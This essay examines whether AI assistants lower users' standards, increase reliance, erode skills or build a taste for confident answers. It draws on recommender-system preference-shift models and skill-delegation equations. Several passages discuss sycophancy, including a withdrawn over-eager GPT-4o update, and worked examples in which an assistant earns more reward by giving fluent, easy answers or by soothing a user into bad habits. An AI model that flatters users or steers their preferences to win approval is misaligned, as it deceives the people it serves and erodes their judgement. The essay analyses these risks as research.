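# Do AI assistants make their users easier to satisfy? Lowered standards, reliance, skill loss and the taste for confident answers

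## The recommender prediction and four ways it might apply to assistants

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, usually to increase clicks, viewing time or return visits. Social networks, online shops and video sites all use them. Early systems mostly showed people whatever they seemed most likely to click next, but companies have increasingly trained them on engagement over longer periods. Researchers who model that kind of training predict that it will push people toward tastes the system can easily satisfy. The same may hold for AI assistants, language models such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer requests and do tasks in conversation, though it takes some thought to say what an easily satisfied user of an assistant would look like.

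Suppose a user of Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images, likes hand-cut woodworking joints and kitchen makeovers about equally. The site has a few hundred good pictures of joints and a practically endless supply of makeovers. If her tastes stay the same, her home feed runs short of joints within months and she opens the app less. But if seeing a steady run of makeovers turns her into an enthusiast, the feed can keep her interested indefinitely. She clicks about as many pictures in one evening either way, but over a year she clicks more if her tastes shift. Training that counts clicks over the whole year therefore rewards changing her tastes, even if no engineer intends it.

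Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why a recommender can get more engagement from one taste than another. More content may exist for that taste, or people may hold it more strongly. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, add that software that has to guess what people will choose does better once their choices become easier to guess. The support for these claims came from argument and simulation, and Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this sort occurs in practice.

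### What each system chooses, and what its training rewards

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to show or say, given what has happened so far. A recommender's policy uses a person's history to pick an item from an existing stock. Pinterest's engineers would ideally reward the policy when a user comes back and stays active, but returns are rare, arrive late and are hard to attribute to any one image. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, therefore looked for early behaviour that predicts a later return. They found that saving images, following a chain of related ones and exploring several topics in depth did so. Users who skimmed many categories were less likely to return, after adjusting for how much each user had seen. Pinterest now trains its ranking on the useful early signals.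 Rewarding something a user does within minutes can thus give training a long time horizon, meaning that the rewards it counts reach far into the future.

An assistant chooses words, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers usually train it. They start with a model already trained on a large amount of text and fine-tune it on examples of good responses. They then have it answer prompts, rate the answers with a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to make higher-rated answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers.

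People cannot rate every answer that training generates, so developers build a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers from human judgements. In the common version a person sees two answers to the same request and picks one. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and its own training fits the scores to the choices through

$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

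When two answers have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either, and when one leads by 2, the judge picks it about 88% of the time. Anything that sways the judges affects the score, even if it has nothing to do with quality. For that reason, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which used this method on Meta's social chat characters, filtered its answer pairs by differences in length and emoji count.

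It matters who judges an assistant's replies. Anthropic pays crowd workers to select preferred answers, among other tasks, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, instead used feedback from Meta's users to train a reward model that predicts which replies will get a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who were going to stay anyway may give more hearts. Still, it means that a reward for a single reply can partly reflect long-run engagement, much as Pinterest's saves do.

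User approval can also influence assistants through the choice of which model to release. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and soon withdrew it as too eager to please. OpenAI explains that it released the update because users in a small live test liked it, although some expert testers felt something was off. According to OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company does not aim at time spent but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is very different from training a model on that measure. How much a release test could reward slow changes in users also depends on how long the test runs, and the live tests that Nie and colleagues report lasted seven days each.

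### Where an assistant differs from a feed

The woodworking problem mostly disappears for an assistant, because it writes its answers and can't run out of them. A similar problem remains because some answers take more effort than others. On a hard question, a fluent, confident answer is much easier to produce than a correct one, so a user who is content with fluency is easier to serve.

Users can also often check what an assistant gives them, for example by running code, whereas no fact settles whether a kitchen is pretty. Nie and colleagues draw a similar contrast for developers, who have objective tests and verifiable rewards when they build assistants for practical work but only vague, subjective goals when they build social chat. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, argues that people trying to get something done are less forgiving than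 a benchmark. Cursor makes a coding tool, and coding is close to the most favorable case for this argument. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract or advice about a marriage has far less to check the answer against. Users may also check less the longer they use an assistant. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes users who correct the system less and less until correction seems optional.

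Finally, much of an assistant's training happens before users interact with it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that no interactions with that model went into its training, though conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex may have. So if a model changes its users after release, the change cannot raise that model's reward; it can at most affect the data used to train a successor. Cursor is an exception, because Jackson and colleagues collect users' responses to their coding model and ship a retrained version as often as every five hours. But their feedback arrives within about an hour of each suggested edit, so the reward is unlikely to depend on what a programmer will be like next year.

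### Four claims that a study could test

A person has become easier to satisfy if they give more approval or engagement for the same answers, or the same amount for answers that are easier to produce. Four changes in users might fit this definition, and each needs to be stated so that a result could count against it.

**Standards fall.** The claim is that after using an assistant for a while, people require less of an answer and accept some they would once have rejected. A direct test would have the same people judge a fixed set of answers, graded separately by experts, before and after a period of use, and would include a comparison group that doesn't use the assistant. If users accepted more of the weak answers afterwards, that would support the claim. No change would count against it, and a drop, which is possible because seeing good answers may well make people fussier, would count against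 it more strongly. Rising satisfaction with a product whose model keeps improving isn't evidence either way. A person may accept more because she wants less or because she now believes the assistant is usually right, and Ashton and Franklin complain that researchers blur this distinction by using "preference" loosely enough to cover beliefs. Telling her which answers are wrong before she rates them would help separate the two explanations.

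**Reliance grows.** Reliance is how much a person hands over to the assistant or acts on without checking. Evidence for the claim would be people delegating more, or following wrong advice more often, while the assistant stays the same; flat reliance would be evidence against it. If reliance rose where the assistant proved accurate and fell where it erred, that would suggest people were learning what the tool is good for, which is not the worry behind the prediction. Usage figures alone are weak evidence. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 76% of participants used language models more often in 2025 than in 2023, but 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

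**Unaided skill falls.** Testing this requires measuring how well people work without the assistant. It would support the claim if users' scores fell from their own earlier levels by more than the scores of comparable people who had worked without the tool throughout. Unchanged scores would count against it. The earlier score is essential because deskilling means losing an ability one had. A student who relied on an assistant throughout a course and learned little has a real problem, but it isn't deskilling. A single test on the first day without the tool can also mislead, because a low score may reflect disruption rather than lost skill.

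**Confidence comes to count for more, relative to correctness.** Suppose people rate answers that vary independently in whether they are right and in how sure they sound, and suppose their approval roughly follows

$$\text{approval} = a + b\cdot\text{correct} + c\cdot\text{confident}.$$

The claim is that $c/b$ rises with use. A steady or falling ratio would count against it, and we would expect the ratio to fall among people who had been misled by a confident mistake. A large $c$ on the first day shows only that people like confidence, which they may have done before they used an assistant. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently while unsure of it, so users do meet such answers, but this doesn't show whether meeting them changes what people reward.

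### Three questions for every study, and two kinds of drift

Three questions apply to every study of these claims: does the user change, does the change make the user easier to satisfy, and does the assistant's training produce the change? Evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all three. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), for instance, the share of people who would choose an AI for talking about personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% over a month of daily conversations on personal topics, and hardly moved in a group that talked about other things. This shows that the users changed, but not whether they became willing to put up with worse conversations or whether anything in the model's training was responsible.

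Even to tell whether a system changes its users, researchers need a baseline for how those users would have changed without it, because tastes change anyway. For recommenders, Carroll and colleagues approximate this baseline with a feed of random items. Random answers from an assistant would not approximate having no assistant, so studies of assistants have to compare users with people who don't use one or who use a different one.

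Losing a skill doesn't necessarily make a user easier to satisfy. Suppose a bookkeeper who wrote her own spreadsheet formulas for ten years now has an assistant write them, and after a year she can no longer build a complicated one from memory. Her accounts must still match the bank statement to the cent, so she rejects any formula that leaves a difference, just as she did before. She may even be harder to please, since she can't repair a nearly right formula herself. But if she had no bank statement and could check a formula only by reading it, she would lose the ability to check along with the skill, and would start accepting wrong formulas that looked plausible.

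Preference drift is a change over time in what a person likes, wants or accepts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes precise the distinction between drift that a system produces because its training rewarded the results and drift that is only a side effect. In the paper's example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health scored better in training than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, which is steered drift. If Alice had merely forgotten how to plan a meal because the assistant did it well, and nothing in training had rewarded her forgetting, that would be side-effect drift.

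Their definitions help separate side-effect drift from steered drift. A policy influences a person if her way of evaluating things develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences her. Side-effect drift requires only influence, while steered drift also requires that the objective create this incentive and that training lead the system to act on it. The most direct test would compare assistants that differ only in whether their reward counts users' later approval. If users drift less when it doesn't, the drift was at least partly steered. Shortening the time horizon is a cruder test, since a system trained only on the next click can still change people, as clickbait does.

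An in-between case is the most likely to cause confusion. Suppose annotators like flattering answers, training on their choices produces a flattering assistant, and its users slowly come to expect flattery. Training caused the flattery and the flattery changed the users, but the reward would have been the same if no user had changed, so this is side-effect drift. Training a successor on those users' ratings doesn't alter that by itself, because the successor is fitted to tastes that have already changed and gets no reward for changing them. A company that tested several models for six months and kept the one that retained the most users would come much closer to steering, even if each model was trained to optimise only its next reply.

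## What the recommender models prove and assume

The woodworking example assumes that a run of makeovers can turn someone into an enthusiast, and that a recommender will learn this in training. Carroll and colleagues built both assumptions into the main simulation in their 2022 paper, then compared how different kinds of training affected the same simulated people. Their 2024 paper uses much smaller examples, which a reader can check by hand, and adds a theorem.

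### The 2022 simulation

The model describes a person's preferences at time $t$ by a list of numbers $u_t$, one for each feature that content can have. Each item has a matching list $x_t$, and the engagement a person gets from an item is the product of the two:

$$\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^{\top}x_t.$$

Suppose the two features are joints and makeovers. A person with preferences (0.8, 0.6) gets a value of 0.8 from a picture that shows only joints, (1, 0), and 0.6 from one that shows only makeovers, (0, 1). If her preferences move to (0, 1), she gets 0 from the first picture and 1 from the second.

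At each step the recommender shows a slate, which is a list of items, and the user picks one. Her choice depends on how common each kind of item is in the slate and on how much she would enjoy it:

$$P(\text{picks } x) \propto P(x \text{ in slate})\, e^{\beta\, x^{\top}u_t}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how closely her choices follow her preferences. When $\beta$ is zero she picks at random from the slate, and at high values she nearly always takes the item she likes best.

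The recommender has access to slates and choices but not to $u_t$, which is part of a hidden state $z_t$ containing everything about the user that affects her later behaviour. In the simulation, $z_t$ consists of her preferences and her expectations about future feeds. Those expectations overreact to what she is shown. If a slate is two thirds makeovers and one third joints, she expects later ones to be about 89% makeovers. She then tends to adopt preferences that would let her enjoy the feed she expects, while still giving weight to what she likes now. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people choose their own preferences. They therefore built the users' drift toward whatever fills their feeds into the simulation.

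The researchers also decided which tastes would be easy to satisfy. Every taste in the simulation has the same strength and the same amount of content available, but $\beta$ varies across the range of tastes, with one peak of 1 and another of 4. Users near the second peak choose much more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. This tests whether predictable people are easier to serve, but not whether a larger stock of makeovers would have the same effect.

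Carroll and colleagues use random slates as a baseline and call the drift in preferences under them a natural preference shift. They valued the items users picked under each policy in three ways: by the preferences users had at the time, by those they started with, and by those they would have had under random slates. A policy that greatly changes a user's preferences can do very well on the first measure and badly on the other two.

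When users were shown random slates, most drifted to the less predictable of the two points. A policy trained over a long horizon moved users to the more predictable point and concentrated them there. A policy trained only on the next choice moved them in the same direction, but less far. A third policy was also trained over the long horizon, but on all three measures, so it was penalised for moving people away from where they started or where they would otherwise have gone.

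| Policy | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random slates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the summed score (the rows don't add up exactly because of rounding), the long-horizon policy scored 35% below the short-horizon one, which scored 40% below the penalised one. The second gap is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalised policy on the same sum they used to judge it. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement in the first column slight, but 5.28 is about 30% less than 7.49, and few companies would consider that a small loss.

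Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they say that not every real setting will be like that. Their simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, so none of them could get bored and stop using the system. This simplification matters a lot for assistants, as the worked example below shows.

Ashton and Franklin object to using random slates as the baseline. People sometimes want their tastes to change, as one of the two does, who dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. A recommender that helped would be penalized for departing from random slates. They think a system has to learn which changes its users would welcome. This is a fair criticism of the penalty as a remedy, but it weakens the prediction less, because a user can become easier to satisfy whether or not she welcomes the change.

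Drift doesn't require a long horizon either. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender whose learning rule assumes fixed tastes, although its users' tastes move toward whatever it recommends. The rule doesn't reward changing users, yet their long-run tastes depend on how often the recommender tries something new, and one that mostly repeats its best guess can polarise them. This is side-effect drift, so finding that a real feed has changed people would not by itself show that training had led it to steer them.

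### What happens with real feeds

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment on real people that is close to the random-slate baseline. For most of 2023, an Indian platform similar to TikTok replaced personalised feeds with random posts for about 2 million users and kept them for about 6 million others. Kalra looked mainly at "toxic" posts, meaning abusive posts that often target India's Muslim minority. Over the first month, active Hindi-language users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the platform.

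They shared only 20% fewer toxic posts, though, because the fraction they shared of those they saw rose by 18%. That fraction should have fallen if the taste for such posts depended on a steady supply. Users who had previously seen very little toxic content got somewhat more of it from the random feed but didn't share more. A later survey of over 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a gap of five percentage points.

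Kalra also estimates that cutting exposure by 1% reduces toxic sharing by just 0.16%. In the model behind this figure, each user's own taste is fixed, and exposure affects sharing only by changing her sense of what her group finds acceptable. The figure is useful for judging how much exposure affects sharing, but it isn't separate evidence that tastes stay fixed, because that is an assumption of the model.

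Removing a personalised feed may also fail to undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably, and 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account. People who switched the other way showed no comparable shift. Party loyalty didn't change in either group.

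Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this asymmetry. People who start following an activist because the algorithm showed them his posts still see those posts after they turn the algorithm off. The researchers also caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in unrecorded ways, and only about 1,200 participants began on it. Still, the result weakens any inference from Kalra's experiment that the original feed had never influenced people, because most people in that experiment had been on the platform for some time before their feeds became random.

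Opinions about Ukraine are at best indirect evidence for the prediction that a feed makes people easier to satisfy. To test that directly, researchers would have to show both groups the same posts afterwards and compare their responses. Engagement on X rose when people switched the algorithm on, but they may simply have been getting posts they liked better. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, against 2,800 in the chronological feed.

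A lasting rise in engagement may reflect a recommender that has adapted to its users, rather than much change in the users themselves. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a temporary campaign, meant to do some social good, left people more engaged with a platform after it ended. The paper attributes this largely to the recommender, which had learned from what people did during the campaign and rearranged their feeds accordingly.

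Other experiments are poorly suited to detecting slow changes in taste. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, recommendations had little effect on political beliefs, but participants watched for only 23 minutes on average. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment with about 900,000 Spotify users that compared personalised podcast recommendations with a list of the most popular podcasts. The experiment measured what people streamed while the recommendations differed, which can change even if their tastes don't.

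There is decent evidence that a feed can change people's opinions and the accounts they follow within weeks, and some evidence that at least one strong taste barely responds. None of these studies compared a recommender trained over a long horizon with one trained over a short one, so the steering part of the prediction still rests on the models.

### Rewards that change along with the person

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues asks whose preferences a system is serving when those preferences change along the way. It gives a person a state $\theta$, which covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, and lets each state come with its own reward function $R_\theta$. A system that adds up clicks or approval as they arrive is then maximising

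$$R_{\theta_1}(\text{step } 1) + R_{\theta_2}(\text{step } 2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_H}(\text{step } H),$$

where $H$ is the time horizon and $\theta_t$ is whatever state the person is in at step $t$, including one that the system put him in.

In the paper's example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and a system can either show him some or leave him alone. The first time it shows him one, he hates it, and the system loses 100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each further theory earns 100. Over $H$ steps the total is

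$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

Converting Bob is a loss over a horizon of one step, breaks even over two, and is the system's best choice over any longer horizon. Bob would have been appalled at the start, but this does not affect the total.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple models with two reward functions, no randomness and no way for the person to change back. If the average reward per step that a system can eventually get from the changed person exceeds the best it could get by leaving him as he was, then changing him is optimal over any long enough horizon. The reasoning is the same as with Bob, since the system loses reward once by changing him and then keeps receiving the extra reward. The theorem is about the best possible policy and doesn't show whether training would find it.

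Lengthening the horizon can also remove a bad incentive. A system optimized only for the next click will serve clickbait. But if clickbait makes people lose trust in their recommendations, a system that also counts next month's clicks is rewarded for avoiding it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Much the same applies to an assistant that wins approval with a glib answer but loses the user's trust a month later.

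Scoring everything by the preferences a person had at the start can solve these problems, but it can also lock those preferences in. It works for Bob the sceptic, whom the system leaves alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, every theory the system shows him will always count as a success, and if he begins to lose interest, the best policy under this scoring is to draw him back in. Asking him again later may not help, because someone whom a system has kept in a state will often say he likes it there.

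A fixed reward can even push people away from the preferences it was based on. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that scores his whole life by his original ambition will persuade him to become a poet and keep him at it. The paper compares eight ways of choosing which preferences should count and finds that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that in many cases the system does best by doing nothing.

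If an assistant's reward is fixed by the user's initial preferences, it gains nothing from lowering her standards, because an answer she would once have rejected still counts as a failure. But the assistant would also keep spelling out every step for a user who wanted that as a beginner, long after she had learned the subject.

### A worked example for an assistant

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from any study. An exacting user asks her assistant one hard question per session, and the assistant's reward is 1 if she approves of the answer and 0 if she doesn't. She approves half of its best answers. The assistant could instead give easy answers, fluent ones that take no real work. She rejects those for three sessions, but by then her standard has fallen, and from the fourth session on she approves 90% of them. After $T$ sessions the expected totals are

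$$\text{best answers: } 0.5T, \qquad \text{easy answers: } 0.9(T-3) \text{ for } T \ge 3.$$

After six sessions, the best answers still have the higher total score, 3.0 to 2.7. The easy answers lead 3.6 to 3.5 after seven sessions and 15.3 to 10 after twenty. A learner that counts only the current session never switches to easy answers, because they would score 0 in that session and the best answers would score 0.5. Switching also never helps if the user's standard stays the same, because the easy answers then keep scoring 0.

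More generally, suppose the assistant earns $p$ per session with its best answers, and $q$ per session with easy ones after $k$ sessions of earning nothing. Lowering the standard then pays once

$$T > \frac{qk}{q-p}.$$

Here the threshold is 6.75 sessions, but it is quite sensitive to how far her standard falls. If she ends up approving only 60% of the easy answers, switching brings no net gain until session 19.

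The example also assumes that she stays through three bad sessions in a row, much as the users in the 2022 simulation had to pick something from every slate. Real people can leave, and on the Indian platform, users whose feeds became random cut their time by about a third. Suppose a fraction of the assistant's users quit for good during the three bad sessions, while nobody quits over its best answers. If that fraction is at least four in nine, the easy answers bring in at most $0.5(T-3)$ per original user, which is always less than the $0.5T$ from the best answers. Easy access to a rival product may therefore protect users' standards better than any change to the reward, provided they can tell that the answers have got worse.

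### What the result needs

Training will make users easier to satisfy in this way only if five conditions all hold. The conditions don't apply equally to lower standards, reliance, skill loss and the taste for confidence.

1. *Preferences move with exposure.* This bears most directly on standards and on the taste for confidence. What a user accepts, or the weight she gives to a confident tone, has to shift because of the answers she has been getting. Skill and reliance aren't preferences, so they need a counterpart: a skill has to fade when the assistant does the work, and handing over some tasks has to lead to handing over more. The recommender models leave both out, though other models cover skill and tastes that develop along with a system's output. The field evidence suggests that some attitudes meet this condition and that others may not.

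2. *The easier state is within reach.* The assistant has to be able to get the user there with the answers it gives, before she leaves or discovers that they are wrong. This limits standards and the taste for confidence most, and it limits them more for code, which a user can run, than for a contract summary. Skill loss comes in here too when, as with the bookkeeper, it takes away the ability to check.

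3. *The reward counts under the changed preference.* The user's own later approval has to feed back into training. If experts with a fixed standard grade the answers, or an automatic test does, then a user who has become less demanding earns the assistant nothing. That blocks the incentive for standards and confidence, where the change is in the very judgement that supplies the reward. Reliance is different, since a company that rewards return visits or the number of delegated tasks pays for it directly. Skill loss pays only when it leads to more approval or more use. How far developers train assistants on rewards of this kind is a question for experiments and company records.

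4. *The horizon is long enough.* Skill loss probably faces the hardest test here, because an ability built up over ten years is unlikely to fade in a week. Standards might shift over a handful of sessions, as in the example. Confidence may need hardly any horizon at all. Carroll and colleagues point out that when people rate an exchange afterwards, a system can gain by persuading them before they rate it, even with a horizon of one step. A persuasive tone can therefore pay within a single answer, although a lasting change in the user's taste for it would still take longer to pay off.

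5. *Training can discover the strategy.* A policy may be the best one available and still never turn up in training. In the worked example the assistant has to fail three times running before it sees any benefit. If it tries an easy answer in one session out of twenty, at random, it will string three together from any given starting point once in 8,000 attempts. That makes a sudden drop in standards hard to stumble on. A gradual one is easier, because slightly easier answers would start to win slightly more approval along the way, and training could follow that trail. Reliance may be the easiest of the four to discover, since each extra task that a user hands over can bring its own reward at once.

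## Models of skill loss and of tastes that follow a model's output

The recommender models leave out skill and reliance. To include them, *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) uses two equations that describe how practice, forgetting and handing work to AI affect one another.

### Skill and delegation

They consider a person who faces a long run of similar tasks, does some herself and delegates the rest to an AI. Her skill is $s$ and the share of tasks she delegates is $d$, both between 0 and 1. A dot marks the rate at which a quantity changes:

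$$\dot s = s(1-s)\big[(1-d)(1-s) - \Delta\, d\, s\big]$$

$$\dot d = \kappa\, d(1-d)\big[(1-s)^2 - (1-a)^2\big]$$

In the first equation, her skill grows through learning and shrinks through forgetting. She learns only from the share of tasks she does herself, $1-d$, and learns less as she improves because she makes fewer mistakes to learn from. She forgets faster the more she delegates and the more skill she has to lose, and $\Delta$ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. In the second equation, $a$ is the AI's skill, and the two squared terms measure how far her work and the AI's work fall short of perfect. Delegation rises when the AI does better than she does and falls when it does worse, at a speed set by $\kappa$. The factors $s(1-s)$ and $d(1-d)$ keep $s$ and $d$ between 0 and 1.

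By default Huang and Vishnoi set the AI's skill at 0.5, $\Delta$ at 2 and $\kappa$ at 3. Delegation then holds steady only if her skill is also 0.5. At that skill, learning and forgetting cancel when

$$d = \frac{1-a}{1-a+\Delta a} = \frac{0.5}{0.5+1} = \frac13.$$

This balance is unstable. Each level of skill has a threshold of delegation. Everyone who starts above it ends up delegating everything and losing the skill completely, and everyone who starts below it ends up fully skilled and delegating nothing.

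Small differences in initial delegation can therefore lead to very different outcomes. When the equations are run for two people who both start with skill 0.4, the one who initially delegates 20% of her tasks improves until she overtakes the AI, then gradually stops using it. The one who starts at 30% also improves at first, to a skill of about 0.43, but her delegation grows faster than her skill and she eventually loses all her skill. An early skill test would have shown both of them improving.

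If delegation stays fixed, skill settles at $(1-d)/(1-d+\Delta d)$ wherever it started. At a constant 30%, that is $0.7/1.3$, or about 0.54, so in this model an employer who capped delegation at 30% would get a mediocre but stable workforce. The two extreme outcomes appear only because people adjust how much they delegate based on how well the AI is doing.

Huang and Vishnoi stress that the skill loss in their model doesn't require a misaligned incentive. The AI has no reward and learns nothing, and the person makes a sensible comparison each time between her own work and the AI's. The skill loss is side-effect drift. It can still make her easier to satisfy in one of the senses defined earlier, because she hands more and more work to an AI that never improves. Her standard need not have changed, since an outside evaluator judges the work throughout and the AI only has to do better than she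 does as her ability declines.

A more skilled AI makes the bad outcome more likely. When the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the unstable balance is at skill 0.8 and a delegation share of only 11%. Overestimating the AI has the same effect, because users respond to the skill they think it has. An assistant that sounds too confident could therefore increase reliance even if no one's taste for confidence changed.

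Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI will, after some finite time, do worse with it than she would have done without it. But their equations also imply that anyone who practises without AI approaches perfect skill, so any imperfect AI must eventually fall behind. This makes the long-run comparison less informative, because most people level off well short of perfection at most things. For them, an AI that is better than they would ever become on their own might remain a net gain.

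The two opposite outcomes don't depend on the exact equations. Huang and Vishnoi still find them, partly by simulation, when they add random noise, several skills or an AI whose performance varies from task to task. If people learn something from reading the AI's output, the low outcome rises above zero but remains. Huang and Vishnoi say they have not calibrated the model to real people, so the figure of one third reflects the default settings and doesn't show how much delegation is safe.

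### A model in which effort builds skill

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, get to lower skill by a shorter route. A worker's output depends on a total input

$$x = e + h(s,a),$$

where $e$ is effort and $h$ is whatever skill $s$ and AI assistance $a$ contribute together. Effort has a constant cost per unit, and extra input adds less and less to output, so there is a level of input at which more effort stops being worthwhile. Suppose that level is 10, skill contributes 3 and the AI contributes 2. The worker puts in 5 units of effort. If a better AI contributes 4, she puts in 3, and her output is the same as before.

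Effort and the contribution of AI are thus perfect substitutes. Effort also builds skill in this model, so lower skill follows almost from the assumption alone. The model allows skill and AI to combine in other ways than the simple addition in the example, but effort always drops by exactly as much as $h$ rises, until it reaches zero. In practice, effort can also increase with AI use. Aouad and colleagues cite research on mathematics learning in which stronger students gained more from AI because they put more effort in alongside it.

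Their less obvious result is that more AI assistance can lower average output. A better AI never makes a worker at a given skill level less productive. But it leads people to put in less effort, so fewer of them are at the high skill levels where output is greatest, and that loss can outweigh the direct gain.

Aouad and colleagues also show that relying more on an AI that sometimes fails can reduce output, even if users' skills stay the same. Suppose the AI becomes more capable when it works but fails as often as before. People who rely on it put in less effort, so they produce less when it fails.

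### The claim of a threshold at 0.85

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) make the bolder claim that human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert human performance. Their equations closely resemble Huang and Vishnoi's, but add social pressure to delegate when others do. In their simulations, people keep more than 80% of full capability while the AI is below 80% of expert performance, but only 16% when it reaches 90%.

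The figure of 0.85 comes from those simulations, which assume, among other things, that AI can take on 70% of the tasks in a field. In the underlying equations, the state in which people keep all their skill remains stable until the AI fully matches human experts. Skill collapses earlier in the simulations because random shocks push simulated people across the dividing line. With different settings, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

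The model has little data behind it. Park and colleagues estimated rates of forgetting in school mathematics, colonoscopy, navigation and flying by fitting one number to one observed decline in each. Such a fit is always possible, and they acknowledge that it leaves "zero degrees of freedom". For pilots, they also treated a 38% failure rate on a task as a 38% loss of capability.

They then fitted the model to 102 national averages from the PISA school mathematics tests in 15 countries. With only three parameters, it accounted for 95% of the variation. However, they used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and the scores end in 2022, before pupils had assistants like today's. Because they took delegation from outside data, the fit can't test their equation for how delegation grows, which is essential to the collapse. Many explanations that involve no forgetting could also explain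 a slow fall in scores as the internet spread.

Park and colleagues at least make a prediction that could be proved wrong. They measure AI capability by comparing benchmark scores with those of human experts, and by that measure GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in March 2023.

### Tastes that follow the output

Studying users' standards and their taste for confident answers requires a different kind of model, in which an assistant's answers change what people like, and people's choices change the answers. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes one. In each round, a generative model produces several outputs, users pick the one they prefer, and the developer retrains the model on those picks. Users' tastes then move partway toward the average of the retrained model's outputs.

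Suppose an assistant has two styles of answer, confident and hedged. Let $q_x$ be the share of answers in style $x$ and $w_x$ the weight users give to that style. If users choose from a very large set of answers, one round changes these to

$$q_x' = \frac{q_x e^{\tau w_x}}{\sum_y q_y e^{\tau w_y}}, \qquad w_x' = (1-\alpha)w_x + \alpha q_x'.$$

The sum runs over both styles. The sharpness $\tau$ sets how closely choices follow tastes, and the adaptation rate $\alpha$ sets how far tastes move toward the new output.

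This illustrative example starts with equal confident and hedged shares, a weight of 0.6 on confidence and 0.4 on hedging, a sharpness of 1 and an adaptation rate of 0.2. In the first round the confident share rises from 0.50 to $e^{0.6}/(e^{0.6}+e^{0.4})$, or 0.55. The weight on confidence then becomes $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.55$, or 0.59. In the second round the confident share reaches 0.59. The last column of the table gives what the share would have been if tastes had stayed at 0.6 and 0.4.

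| Round | Confident share | Weight on confidence | Confident share with fixed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Most of the change in the assistant would have happened even if its users' tastes had stayed the same. Users' taste for confidence even falls at first, because the early answers are more evenly mixed than their tastes. So if assistants become more confident from one version to the next, that is poor evidence that people have come to want more confidence. Developers may have retrained the assistants repeatedly on the same mild preference.

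By round ten, though, the users really have become easier to satisfy with confident answers and harder to satisfy with hedged ones. They now score a confident answer at 0.81, up from 0.60, and a hedged one at 0.19, down from 0.40. This is side-effect drift, as in the earlier case of the flattering assistant. The example leaves out whether the answers are correct, so it can't show whether users now give confidence more weight relative to correctness.

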